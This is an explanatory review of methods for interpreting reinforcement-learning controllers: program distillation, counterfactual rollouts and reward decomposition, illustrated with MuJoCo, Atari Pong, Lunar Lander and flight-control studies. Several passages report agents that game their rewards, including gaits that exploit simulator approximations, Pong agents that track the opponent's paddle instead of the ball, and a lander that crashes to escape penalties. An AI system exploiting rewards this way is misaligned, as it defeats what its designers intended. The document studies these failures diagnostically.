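Claims that one kind of copy is easier to understand than another usually rest on intuition. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements that need no human subjects. They use the time a computer takes to calculate one action to estimate the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. The two can give different results, since a large decision tree can be quick to use but long to read.

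Both measurements depend heavily on how the program is written. A single matrix instruction can perform thousands of multiplications. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation written out in order. Before this step, policies of the same kind had nearly the same measurements regardless of size.

Researchers produced about 40,000 copies of learned controllers, including linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and very small neural networks, for tasks ranging from pole balancing to Atari games and simulated MuJoCo machines. No kind of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and readability on every task. Among tasks with discrete actions, a small neural network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. For continuous control, they report that some fairly readable policies solve HalfCheetah, but they count it as solved at a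 reward of 3,000, less than a third of what the runner studied by Yasui and colleagues earned.

The measurements are consistent with earlier user studies on some points, such as small trees being easier to follow than networks. But they capture only the effort needed to calculate an action.

### When every coefficient is visible

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained controllers that were readable from the start, so fidelity is not an issue. Each action is a weighted sum of the observation features, after rescaling by their average and spread:

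$$a=M\,\frac{o-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

For HalfCheetah, the table $M$ contains 102 numbers. For MuJoCo's simulated humanoid, with 376 observation features and 17 torques, it contains 6,392. These controllers have no hidden layers, memory or conditions, yet the humanoid earned average rewards above 11,500, the highest Mania and colleagues had found in the literature.

In a blog post about the work, Recht (2018) shows four gaits that passed a reward of 6,000, the usual standard for success, and says that none looks particularly realistic. The best controller earned a reward of 11,600 with what he calls a "very goofy gait". With some seeds, training was slow and produced especially peculiar gaits.

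A large coefficient in $M$ linking trunk tilt to a hip torque gives the exact size of that response, and setting the coefficient to zero would show whether the gait depends on it. But an engineer can't tell from the 6,392 numbers in $M$ why the humanoid learned this gait instead of an ordinary run.

Even a complete record of training would not supply the reason. The algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero. In each round it makes random changes $\delta_k$ to the whole table, runs the humanoid with each change added and then subtracted, and updates

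$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\bigl[r(M+\nu\delta_k)-r(M-\nu\delta_k)\bigr]\,\delta_k,$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a run, $\alpha$ and $\nu$ set the size of the steps, $b$ is the number of changes used, and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the rewards. An engineer who saved every $\delta_k$ and every $r$ could account for each coefficient down to the last decimal place. A coefficient grew because random changes that raised it tended to coincide with higher totals. But each total mixes all the reward terms over a whole run, and each change altered thousands of coefficients at once, so the record would not identify the term or the environment feature that favoured the odd gait.

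Recht suggests a cause for the goofy gait. To run quickly, MuJoCo smooths the forces when a foot touches the ground, and he thinks this is partly why the tasks are easy. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), his survey of the field, goes further and suggests that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning to walk sensibly. The gait fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a reward that has no term for natural movement, or with a random search that settled early on a poor solution. An engineer could not tell from $M$ which was responsible.

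## What happens when the situation is changed and the controller runs again?

In a counterfactual rollout, an engineer changes one thing about the situation and runs the same policy again. This can show whether the controller would keep its gait after the change, which even a complete list of its coefficients does not show.

The word "counterfactual" has a narrower meaning in work on classifiers. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe it as a small change to the input that would alter the output, such as a change to a loan application that would get it approved. They argue that this definition does not transfer directly to controllers, which make decisions in sequence. Changing one torque changes the next posture, which changes the next torque, so the engineer has to compare whole stretches of movement.

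### Changing the state, the action or the environment

HalfCheetah normally starts each episode on its feet, so a policy that travels on its back has to flip over every time. An engineer could start HalfCheetah on its back instead. If it begins wiggling forward at once, the gait does not need the momentum of the flip. The engineer could also start it on its feet, already moving at running speed. If it still flips onto its back, the flip is not just a way to get moving from a standstill.

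Yasui and colleagues concluded that their runner selects one of two strides according to its pitch speed, though the physics alone might determine the stride. Starting the body at take-off with a different pitch speed would change both the physics and the policy's input, so it would not separate the two explanations. Feeding the policy a false pitch speed while leaving the body alone would show what the policy contributes.

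To change the action, the engineer overrides the policy's torques for a while and then returns control to it. Suppose that ten time steps of forced torques, or half a second, roll the upside-down runner onto its feet. If the policy then runs normally, it already had the skill and merely never stood up to use it. The effect on reward is

$$\Delta_k=G(a'_0,\dots,a'_{k-1},\text{ then }\pi)-G(\pi),$$

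where both returns start from the same state and $k$ is the number of forced steps. For $k=1$, the average of $\Delta_k$ equals $Q^\pi(s,a'_0)-Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$, so these rollouts can check a learned Q-function. With $k=10$ they measure the value of the whole roll, which the Q-value of a single torque command does not give.

Changes to the environment include a more slippery floor, a missing object or a smaller time step in the physics. HalfCheetah's simulator, for example, advances 0.01 seconds at a time, and the policy chooses new torques every five steps. An engineer who halves the physics step must also double the number of steps between decisions, or the policy will act twice as often and the test will have changed two things. The policy must also respond to the new run as it happens. If the engineer only replays recorded torques, small differences in timing will soon wreck almost any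 gait, even one that doesn't depend on numerical error.

### What has to stay the same

The engineer must keep the policy's weights fixed, along with the averages and spreads that many controllers use to rescale their observations. If the policy has a memory, the engineer must restore that too. Random numbers are easier to forget, and they may set the starting posture, the sensor noise or the policy's choice of action. A difference between two runs could come from any of these rather than from the changed situation.

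*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the controller and its world as four functions. The world's new state depends on its previous state and the last action, and the observation depends on the new state. The controller's memory depends on its earlier memory and the observation, and the action depends on the memory. Every function also takes the same random seed, $\omega$, which supplies all the random numbers. With $\omega$ fixed, the same start always produces the same run, so the analyst can rewind to any step, change one quantity, and run the system again from there. With a physical robot, the analyst can lay it on its back, but cannot return it to the middle of a stride with every joint moving at its earlier speed.

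Reusing the random numbers also saves a great deal of computation. If $X$ and $Y$ are the rewards with and without the change, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 500. If the runs are independent, the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of about 707. If shared random numbers give the rewards a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 224, and the engineer needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. The benefit shrinks if the change quickly makes the runs diverge, as it often will once feet start hitting the ground at different times.

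Reusing a seed after changing the simulation does not guarantee that each part of it gets the same random numbers. If the simulator draws one number per step for an object and the engineer removes that object, every later draw takes a different number from the sequence. Giving each source of randomness its own seed prevents this.

### Observing a correlation and forcing a change

Déletang and colleagues applied their method to six small problems, all in grid worlds where the agent moves in one of four directions. One is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of either the left or the right arm. They trained agent A only in mazes with a sand floor and the pill on the left, or a grass floor and the pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

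In mazes like those in A's training, the two agents looked equally good. When the pill was on the left, each went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor. Causal analysis writes such a forced change as $do(\cdot)$, and its effect here is an average over the two floors:

$$P(\text{left}\mid do(\text{pill left}))=\sum_{f}P(\text{left}\mid f,\text{pill left})\,P(f).$$

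For an agent that responded only to the floor, this would be about a half, because the agent would go left on one floor and right on the other. Agent A scored 0.536. Agent B still scored 0.996. When the researchers changed the floor instead, A's choice followed it with a probability of at least 0.987, while B's stayed near a half. (The published results pair grass with left and sand with right, the reverse of the training mazes, which looks like a labelling slip.)

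Watching A in its usual mazes could not have revealed this, because responding to the floor and responding to the pill always produced the same behavior. Moving the pill exposed the problem but did not identify the floor as the cause. The researchers had to think of the floor and test it separately, which they note can be much harder. A maze has few candidate causes to test, but a running machine has pitch, height, leg phase and several speeds, which all rise and fall together.

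The $do$ probabilities describe what happens on average over fresh random numbers. A counterfactual in the strict sense is about one particular run, such as whether this runner would have flipped if one thing had been different but the sensor noise and the start had been the same. An engineer who keeps $\omega$ can answer both kinds of question.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

The best-documented use of such tests on a learned shortcut is in Atari Pong, a game with a few discrete actions. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

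In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on screen images with PPO, a standard training algorithm. The agents scored 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a good player.

They also built a readable agent. It received a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and the researchers used VIPER to copy its policy into a decision tree. This agent scored 17.2. In the game state they examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. That works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. In 10,000 samples of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle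 had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers suggest that the paddle's position may even be more reliable than the ball's, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To test whether the agents relied on seeing the opponent, the researchers made it invisible while it went on playing. Both the image-based agents and the readable agent fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and trained it again. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent. So the agent could play well without seeing the opponent, and removing that input was enough to stop it from learning to rely on the opponent.

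Hiding the paddle is an imperfect test, since an agent might fail simply because it has never seen a screen without one. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used a subtler change. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so it no longer tracks the ball on its way to the agent. The change was made by overwriting the game's memory, where two cells hold the opponent's position. Overwriting one of them has no effect, because the game recalculates it at the next step. An engineer who changed only that cell would have wrongly concluded that the agent did not rely on the opponent.

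Two later papers repeated the test with other agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of presenting the screen, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compared training algorithms.

| Agent | Ordinary game | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden | Paper |
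|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, images | 16.0 | −12.6 | | *HackAtari* |
| PPO, images | 21.0 | −4.4 | | *Object-Centric Attention* |
| PPO, list of objects | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | *Object-Centric Attention* |
| PPO, images with the background blanked out | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 | *Object-Centric Attention* |
| DQN, images | 19 | −15 | | *Human Intelligence* |
| IMPALA, images | 9 | 6 | | *Human Intelligence* |

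The agent that saw images without a background barely used the shortcut, even though it could still see the opponent and trained on the same game. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, also lost little. Whether agents followed the paddle therefore depended on how they saw the game and, it seems, on how they learned, as well as on the reward.

The drop in score might mean only that the agents cope badly with anything new, not that they were following the paddle. The *Human Intelligence* paper tries to address this objection by using changes that don't make a game harder. In its user study, people trained on the ordinary versions of 15 games, and their scores then rose on the changed versions of 13 of them. The researchers conclude that agents whose scores fall must have learned shortcuts.

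A drop in score after a change doesn't by itself show that a controller relied on a particular shortcut. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one agent's score fell from 32 to 0 when the cars stopped moving. In Breakout, painting the paddle and ball red cut a PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. Unfamiliar input could explain both drops. It could also explain the drop in Pong, since a paddle that stands still while the ball approaches is unfamiliar too. The case that the Pong agent relied on the paddle is still strong, because the tree, the correlation and the retrained agent all support it.

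Among tasks with continuous actions, Hopper's dive at the end of a timed episode would suit this kind of test. The policy that dives receives the time remaining as an input. An engineer could change only this input, so that it shows 200 steps left when 10 remain. If Hopper keeps hopping, the dive depends on the clock. The policy has received each of these readings many times while hopping, so it is much less likely than in Pong to fail because the input is unfamiliar.

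### Searching for better actions

In these tests the engineer chooses the change. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for a sequence of actions that would have earned more reward than a recorded one while staying close to it. They measure closeness by

$$D=\sum_{i}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta},$$

where $a_i$ is the original action, $a'_i$ the alternative and $\delta$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Each term is roughly the proportional change in one action. They then train a new policy, with a modified version of TD3, to maximise the reward minus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is the price of departing from the original.

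One task was insulin control for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. In an example hour of treatment, the original doses produced a reward of 12.8. An alternative set of doses produced 13.7 at a distance of 1.13 from the original, about the same as changing each of 20 doses by 6%. The search can also be limited to doses that follow a fixed rule, such as a doctor's instruction to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

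The other task was a version of Lunar Lander with two continuous engine controls. The search found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings under one gravity setting and 82% when gravity varied. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, gives a combined figure for the two tasks of "over 50–80%" of test cases.

For comparison, rerunning the original lander policy from the same starting states beat the recorded reward in 61% of cases with one gravity setting and 50% with several. The researchers did not fix the random numbers, and they counted a case as a success if any of several attempts did better, so some of the improvements presumably came from luck. The original policy for the single gravity setting had also trained for only 3,000 steps, which probably left plenty of easy improvements to find.

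A second measure weighed the search's gain in reward, relative to the gain from rerunning the old policy, against any extra departure from the original actions.

| Task | One setting | Several settings |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes control | 67% | 86% |
| Lunar Lander | 38% | 94% |

The preference for nearby actions is a serious drawback when the strategy is unusual. Given a recording of the upside-down runner, the search would most likely return a slightly faster wiggle, because running on the feet requires very different torques and $D$ penalises all of them. The recordings in these experiments also lasted only 20 steps, which is one second for HalfCheetah. A runner that spent that second getting up could easily earn less than one that kept wiggling. If a search with a small $\lambda$ and a long recording found an upright run that earned more, it would show that the reward favours running.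 If it found nothing, the cause could be either the reward or the search.

### Setting up a comparison in plain language

Someone who knows the machine may not know how to program these tests. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set them up from questions in ordinary English. Its test system has four connected water tanks. The controller sets two continuous actions, the voltages of two pumps, to keep the two lower tanks at target levels.

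A user can ask for three sorts of change, each over a chosen interval, after which the original policy takes over again. The first holds a pump at a given voltage. The second makes the actions more cautious or more aggressive through

$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\,\bigl(a^{\text{old}}_t-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}\bigr).$$

If the original voltage jumps from 2 to 6 and stays there, smoothing it with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives successive values of 3.2, 4.04 and 4.63. A third kind of change replaces the policy with another controller, such as a simple on-off rule. The language model writes the code for this controller, a second copy of the model checks that the code does what the user asked, and another helps repair errors.

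Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions, some of them about saliency or expected reward. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of them when its instructions included a few worked examples, and for 96.6% without examples. With the smallest model they tried, it was right for 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also filled in the details, such as the interval and the voltage, correctly every time.

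These figures measure whether the system runs the test the user asked for, but not whether its written explanation of the result is true. Kim and colleagues judged that only by examining examples. In one example, a tank's level first moves the wrong way after a change of target, and the user asked whether the opposite control behaviour would reduce this. The system simulated the opposite pump actions, which eased the problem in that tank but made it worse in the other and reduced overall performance. This answer is reasonable and directly supported by the simulated water levels and rewards. But the user has to propose the change, and an irrelevant proposal may still get a fluent reply.

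### Poses and changes that mislead

A simulator lets an engineer create states that the machine could never reach. Lowering the runner's body without bending its legs may put a foot below the ground, and the simulator will then throw the runner upward, much as it did with the vibrating soft robots. Even a physically possible pose may not have occurred in training.

Déletang and colleagues allow such forced states but estimate what follows them from separate rollouts, because ordinary runs contain no examples. The rollouts accurately show what the policy does in those states, but that response may not be relevant to the strategy. An engineer can reduce this risk by starting from a normal run and applying forced torques to reach the new pose, which at least guarantees that the body can get there. Comparing the new observation with the closest ones in the recordings would then show how unfamiliar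 it is.

Many changes also alter several things at once. Less friction makes the feet slip, but it also lowers the speed, changes the timing of each landing and lets the body turn further between steps. If the wiggle collapses, the engineer knows only that it depended on something about the original floor. To narrow this down, the engineer could change the friction under one foot at a time, restore it after a second to see whether the gait recovers, or try many friction values. A gait that fails at 99% of the normal friction probably depends on some fine detail of the contact, whereas one that fails only at 20% may just need a floor that isn't very slippery.

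### What training would have produced

A fixed policy's behavior in a changed environment is a poor predictor of how a policy trained there would behave. *HackAtari* reports both results for several games.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
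| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the old policy failed badly, but PPO learned the changed game about as well as the original. In Frostbite, the old policy's score dropped only a little, which did not predict that new training would triple the score. In Donkey Kong, both versions scored nothing, although people found the game much easier without barrels.

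The same gap would affect a test of the upside-down runner. Its gait might collapse on a slippery floor even if training on that floor would still produce a runner that wiggles on its back, with slightly different torques. The gait might also survive on that floor even if training there would have led to an upright run. If the engineer added a penalty for lying down and ran the finished policy again with the same start and random numbers, every movement would be identical, because the policy does not receive the reward as an input.

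## Which reward terms does the controller expect to gain from?

A penalty for lying down would lower the reward that an upside-down gait earns, even if the gait stayed the same. *Reward decomposition* separates such effects by learning a *component Q-function* for each reward term instead of a single Q-function. An engineer can then see how much reward for speed and how much penalty for energy use the controller expects after a given action.

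### Why a Q-function splits into components

When the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-function:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,r_{i,t}\Bigr]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{i,t}\Bigr]=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

The middle step reorders the additions and uses the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This rule holds even if the terms rise and fall together, as speed and energy use often do. Each term can be a complicated function of the machine's state, and the actions can be torques or joystick moves.

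With a discount factor of 0.99, the HalfCheetah runner that earns about 9.7 per step has a Q-value of roughly 970. The control cost can't exceed 0.6 per step, so it contributes between −60 and 0 to that total, and forward speed contributes between 970 and 1,030.

The components don't include the weights, so an engineer can double the weight on control cost and recalculate the total without further learning. The new total still applies to the old policy, which was trained with the original weight.

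All the components must also describe the same policy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, showed what can happen otherwise. When the agent moves to a new state $s'$, the correct learning target for component $i$ is

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(s',a'),$$

so every component assumes the same next action, the one with the highest total. An earlier method called HRA instead lets each component assume the next action that is best for its own reward.

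The researchers compared HRA's target with the correct one in a grid world with four moves. In one square, moving up would have collected a treasure and ended the episode. HRA's component for gold predicted extra gold after any other move, as though the agent would collect it next. It predicted the same at the next step, so the agent pushed against a wall until time ran out. With the correct target, the learned components came very close to the exact values, which are easy to calculate in such a small world.

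### Comparing two actions term by term

A *reward difference explanation* compares two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same state:

$$\Delta_i=w_i\bigl[Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b)\bigr].$$

Take an invented runner with four reward terms, and suppose that turning over rather than staying upright changes its expected rewards as follows.

| Reward term | Change from turning over |
|---|---|
| Speed | +12 |
| Ground contact | +2 |
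| Energy | −3 |
| Posture | −5 |
| Total | +6 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues also propose a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its positive part is the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. The losses here total 8 and the gain from speed is 12, so speed is enough on its own and ground contact is left out.

The negative part is the smallest set of losses that makes every gain in the positive part necessary. To find it, the engineer removes the smallest gain from the positive part, adds up the rest, and finds the fewest losses whose total exceeds that sum. Speed is the only gain in the positive part, so removing it leaves zero and one loss is enough. The engineer picks the largest loss, which is posture. The short explanation is therefore that more speed outweighs worse posture.

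If speed had gained only 7 and ground contact 4, it would take both gains to outweigh the total loss of 8. Without ground contact, the gain would be 7. The posture loss of 5 is smaller than that, but the posture and energy losses together are larger, so the explanation would include all four terms and be no shorter than the full list.

These comparisons cover single actions, but turning over takes many actions. To compare the whole movement, an engineer can run a counterfactual rollout and add up each reward term separately.

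### A lander that crashed and a jet that lagged

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested their explanations on a version of Lunar Lander with discrete actions, in which the controller fires one of three engines or none. They divided the reward into eight terms, including penalties for crashing and using fuel, and shaping terms for speed, angle and distance from the landing pad.

A controller trained with HRA kept crashing. Shortly before one crash, it preferred leaving the engines off to firing the main one. The difference explanation showed that it expected to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability, and the researchers concluded that it was ending the episode quickly to escape them.

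Two other decomposed algorithms learned to land safely with the same reward, so the reward alone did not make the lander crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues blame HRA's separate training of each component. The explanation correctly showed the values behind the decision, but the problem was how HRA had learned them. An engineer who relied on the explanation alone might well reduce the penalties.

The choices of the controllers that landed safely depended almost entirely on the shaping terms, even close to the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most.

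Lemos applied the same method to a simulated Cessna Citation jet in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (2022). The method needs a short list of actions, so 20 times a second the controller chose whether to raise the elevator angle by 0.1 degrees, lower it by the same amount or leave it unchanged. Three reward terms penalised errors in the pitch angle, forces on the passengers below 0.7 g or above 1.3 g, and flying below 1,900 metres.

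In one test the target called for a rapid pitch down, and the aircraft followed it too slowly. Comparing the elevator angle used at 2.5 seconds with a higher and a lower one explains why. The higher angle would have improved tracking but with a larger expected loss of comfort, while the lower angle would have improved comfort but with a larger expected loss in tracking. The force was already at its lower limit of 0.7 g then, which supports this explanation.

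The altitude values made less sense. At 4.2 seconds, the altitude term slightly favoured the action that would bring the aircraft closer to its lower limit. Lemos often found such values when the aircraft was far above the limit, and suggests that the controller had learned to avoid descending only when the aircraft was already close to it. The value was too small to affect the decision, but it could easily mislead someone who looked at the altitude term alone.

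These comparisons can also miss a cause because of how the reward is written. To steady the training, Lemos multiplied all three terms by 10 whenever the aircraft was at or above 1,915 metres. Since all three are penalties, the same pitch error is penalised only a tenth as much just below that height. A controller might therefore learn to descend to between 1,900 and 1,915 metres. A difference explanation would show the gain under pitch tracking, without indicating that it came from the change in height.

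### Component Q-functions for torques

The algorithms in these two studies compare the value of every available action, which is impossible when the actions are real numbers. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), which avoids this comparison by training a policy network alongside the Q-functions. SAC also rewards the policy for varying its actions, which keeps it exploring.

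SAC-D, a version of SAC, gives each Q-network a separate output for each reward term and one more for the entropy bonus. Each output learns from its own term, and the policy still trains on the weighted total of the outputs. In theory this should leave the policy's training unchanged, but the simplest version of SAC-D scored significantly below ordinary SAC.

Part of the trouble came from how SAC corrects for learned Q-values, which tend to be too high. It trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. Suppose one network predicts 10 for speed and −4 for energy, a total of 6, while the other predicts 8 and −3, a total of 5. Taking the lower value for each term gives 8 and −4, a total of 4, which is lower than either network's estimate. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions from the network with the lower total, here 8 and −3.

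Large errors in one component can also disrupt the others, because the components share most of a network. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tried a second version with CAGrad, a method that changes how much each component counts in a training update. They tested on eight continuous-control tasks (Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), with ten training runs per task. Across all eight, SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more.

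Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than SAC on Ant. Even an untrained Ant seldom falls in a way that ends the episode, so the Q-networks had few examples of early endings. When one occurred, all future speed rewards, control costs and survival bonuses disappeared at once, so every component had a large error. The researchers suggest that SAC suffers less because some of these errors cancel in the total. When they removed the termination rule, SAC-D's performance came much closer to SAC's.

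However, CAGrad slows training. On the harder Bipedal Walker task, SAC made 174 training updates per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made only 26.

### The walker that stood still

A large component doesn't necessarily affect the choice of torques. A constant bonus for staying upright may add hundreds to every Q-value, but if none of the available torques risks a fall, it gives the controller no reason to prefer one over another. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how much the direction of improvement changes when they leave out one component:

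$$I_i=\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the policy's usual action, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points towards torques with a higher predicted value. The paper calls $I_i$ the *influence* of component $i$, and usually expresses it as a fraction of the sum of all the influences.

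The method has been applied to Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged machine has to cross pits and other obstacles. The reward has terms for forward progress, a steady head, control cost and falling. In one run of a trained controller, forward progress had more influence than the falling penalty except at two points, at the edge of a pit and when the walker got stuck. Once stuck, it stood still rather than risk a fall.

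Early in training, walkers often stood still. A walker that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it has many more chances to learn about the falling penalty than about the reward for forward progress. At this stage, the penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the forward component predicted almost no progress. MacGlashan and colleagues inferred that the penalty was discouraging exploration.

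To fix this, they trained new walkers with a weight on falling that they describe as rising from 0.01 to 1 during training. In ten runs of each kind, these walkers made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates than walkers with a constant weight of 1. The exact schedule is unclear because they report that the weight approached 1 after a million updates, but their printed formula would bring it to 0.96 after about 5,000.

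This is good evidence that the falling penalty slowed the walkers' learning. It also shows that standing still was not the best strategy under the full reward, since SAC-D eventually learned to walk even with a constant weight. The researchers used the component values to choose which term to change, then tested that choice with new training runs. However, they did not lower any other weight for comparison, and a penalty for falling is a fairly obvious term to check when a walker stands still. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well influence would identify a less obvious term.

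### A weakness in the influence measure

Influence has a weakness that MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss but that follows from their formula. Leaving component $i$ out of the total removes exactly $w_iQ_i$, so

$$I_i=\lambda\,\bigl\lVert w_i\,\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\bigr\rVert.$$

A reward term's influence is the length of its weighted gradient. Suppose the policy's torques maximize the total value and none is at its limit. No small change in torque can then improve the total, so the weighted gradients add up to zero. If there are only two terms, their weighted gradients are equal in length and opposite in direction, so each term accounts for half of the total influence.

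Consider a machine with a single torque $a$ between −1 and 1, for which the two weighted components are

$$w_1Q_1=1000+0.12\,a,\qquad w_2Q_2=-20-0.1\,a^2.$$

The best torque is 0.6, where the slopes are 0.12 and −0.12. If the speed term were $0.16\,a$ instead of $0.12\,a$, the best torque would be 0.8 and the slopes would be 0.16 and −0.16, but the fractions would still be one half each.

With three or more terms, no fraction can exceed one half under the same conditions. Each gradient has to cancel the sum of the others, so it can't be longer than their lengths added together.

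Under a finished policy, each of HalfCheetah's two reward terms would therefore have a fraction near one half, whether the cheetah ran on its feet or on its back. The fractions wouldn't be exactly equal with SAC, because its bonus for varied actions adds a component and can keep the policy slightly away from the best torques. The rule also fails when a torque is at its limit, so a fraction well above one half means either that this has happened or that the policy has not yet caught up with its Q-function. Policies usually lag in this way early in training, so influence is better suited to watching a walker learn than to explaining a finished gait.

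MacGlashan and colleagues start from a definition that doesn't have this problem:

$$I_i^*=\bigl\lVert\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{-i}(s)\bigr\rVert,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the whole reward and $\pi^*_{-i}$ is the best policy for the reward without term $i$. If we keep later behaviour fixed in the one-torque example, removing control cost raises the best torque from 0.6 to 1, and removing speed lowers it to 0. The changes are 0.4 and 0.6, so the terms no longer tie.

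The full definition also allows later behaviour to change, which would require training a new controller for each missing term. The formula for $I_i$ avoids this training by considering one small improvement to the existing policy. If that policy wiggles on its back, a small improvement only changes the wiggle slightly, so $I_i$ doesn't account for a switch to another way of moving.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

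Comparing component predictions with the rewards that actually arrive can help an engineer find faults in the environment. In Lunar Lander with continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the predicted landing reward stayed flat at the end of a successful flight, although the true expected reward rose as its delivery came closer. They examined the simulator and found that it gives the reward many steps after touchdown. The observation doesn't change during this delay, so the controller could not predict how much longer it would last.

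They added an observation feature for the time since the lander stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns rose from 0.52 to almost 1. Hopper's learned values had a similar fault when its observation left out the time remaining. In Lunar Lander, predictions for the other reward terms were already accurate at the end of the flight, so having a separate prediction for each term made it easier to see which one was the problem.

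An engineer may have a finished controller and a simulator but no component Q-functions from training. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) estimates them afterwards. It runs the policy many times, records the discounted sum of each reward term, and trains a separate network to predict these sums from a state and an action. Some of the runs begin with an action that the policy would not normally take, so the network also learns to predict the sums for those actions.

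CrystalBox was tested on two controllers for internet traffic. One chooses from a short list of quality levels for the next piece of a video, and the other continuously adjusts how fast a computer sends data. For both controllers, CrystalBox predicted the component returns on new recordings of network conditions more accurately than two methods that averaged over sampled futures. It also took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, while the sampling methods took 50 to 250 milliseconds.

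The video controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, though the two states had similar recent histories. LIME, a saliency method that scores features by fitting a simple linear model around one decision, gave nearly the same important features for both choices. The component predictions were more informative, because they showed that the controller expected high quality to make the video stall in the first state but not in the second.

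Patel and colleagues also examined why a video controller lowered the quality when conditions seemed good. When stalling had a weight of 100, the stalling term usually accounted for the largest difference in expected reward between lowering the quality and keeping it. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often, and stalling was less often the main reason. This supported the explanation that the controller had usually lowered the quality to avoid stalling.

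CrystalBox would suit HalfCheetah's speed term because the controller receives some speed reward at every step. A rare penalty would be harder to predict, since most runs would contain no example of it. Patel and colleagues similarly say that sparse rewards can vary so much between runs that a network needs a great deal of data to predict them.

### When the rewards will arrive

Two actions can have similar Q-values even though their rewards arrive at very different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-function by time instead of by reward term:

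$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma^n r_{t+n}\bigr]+\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{n\ge N}\gamma^n r_{t+n}\Bigr].$$

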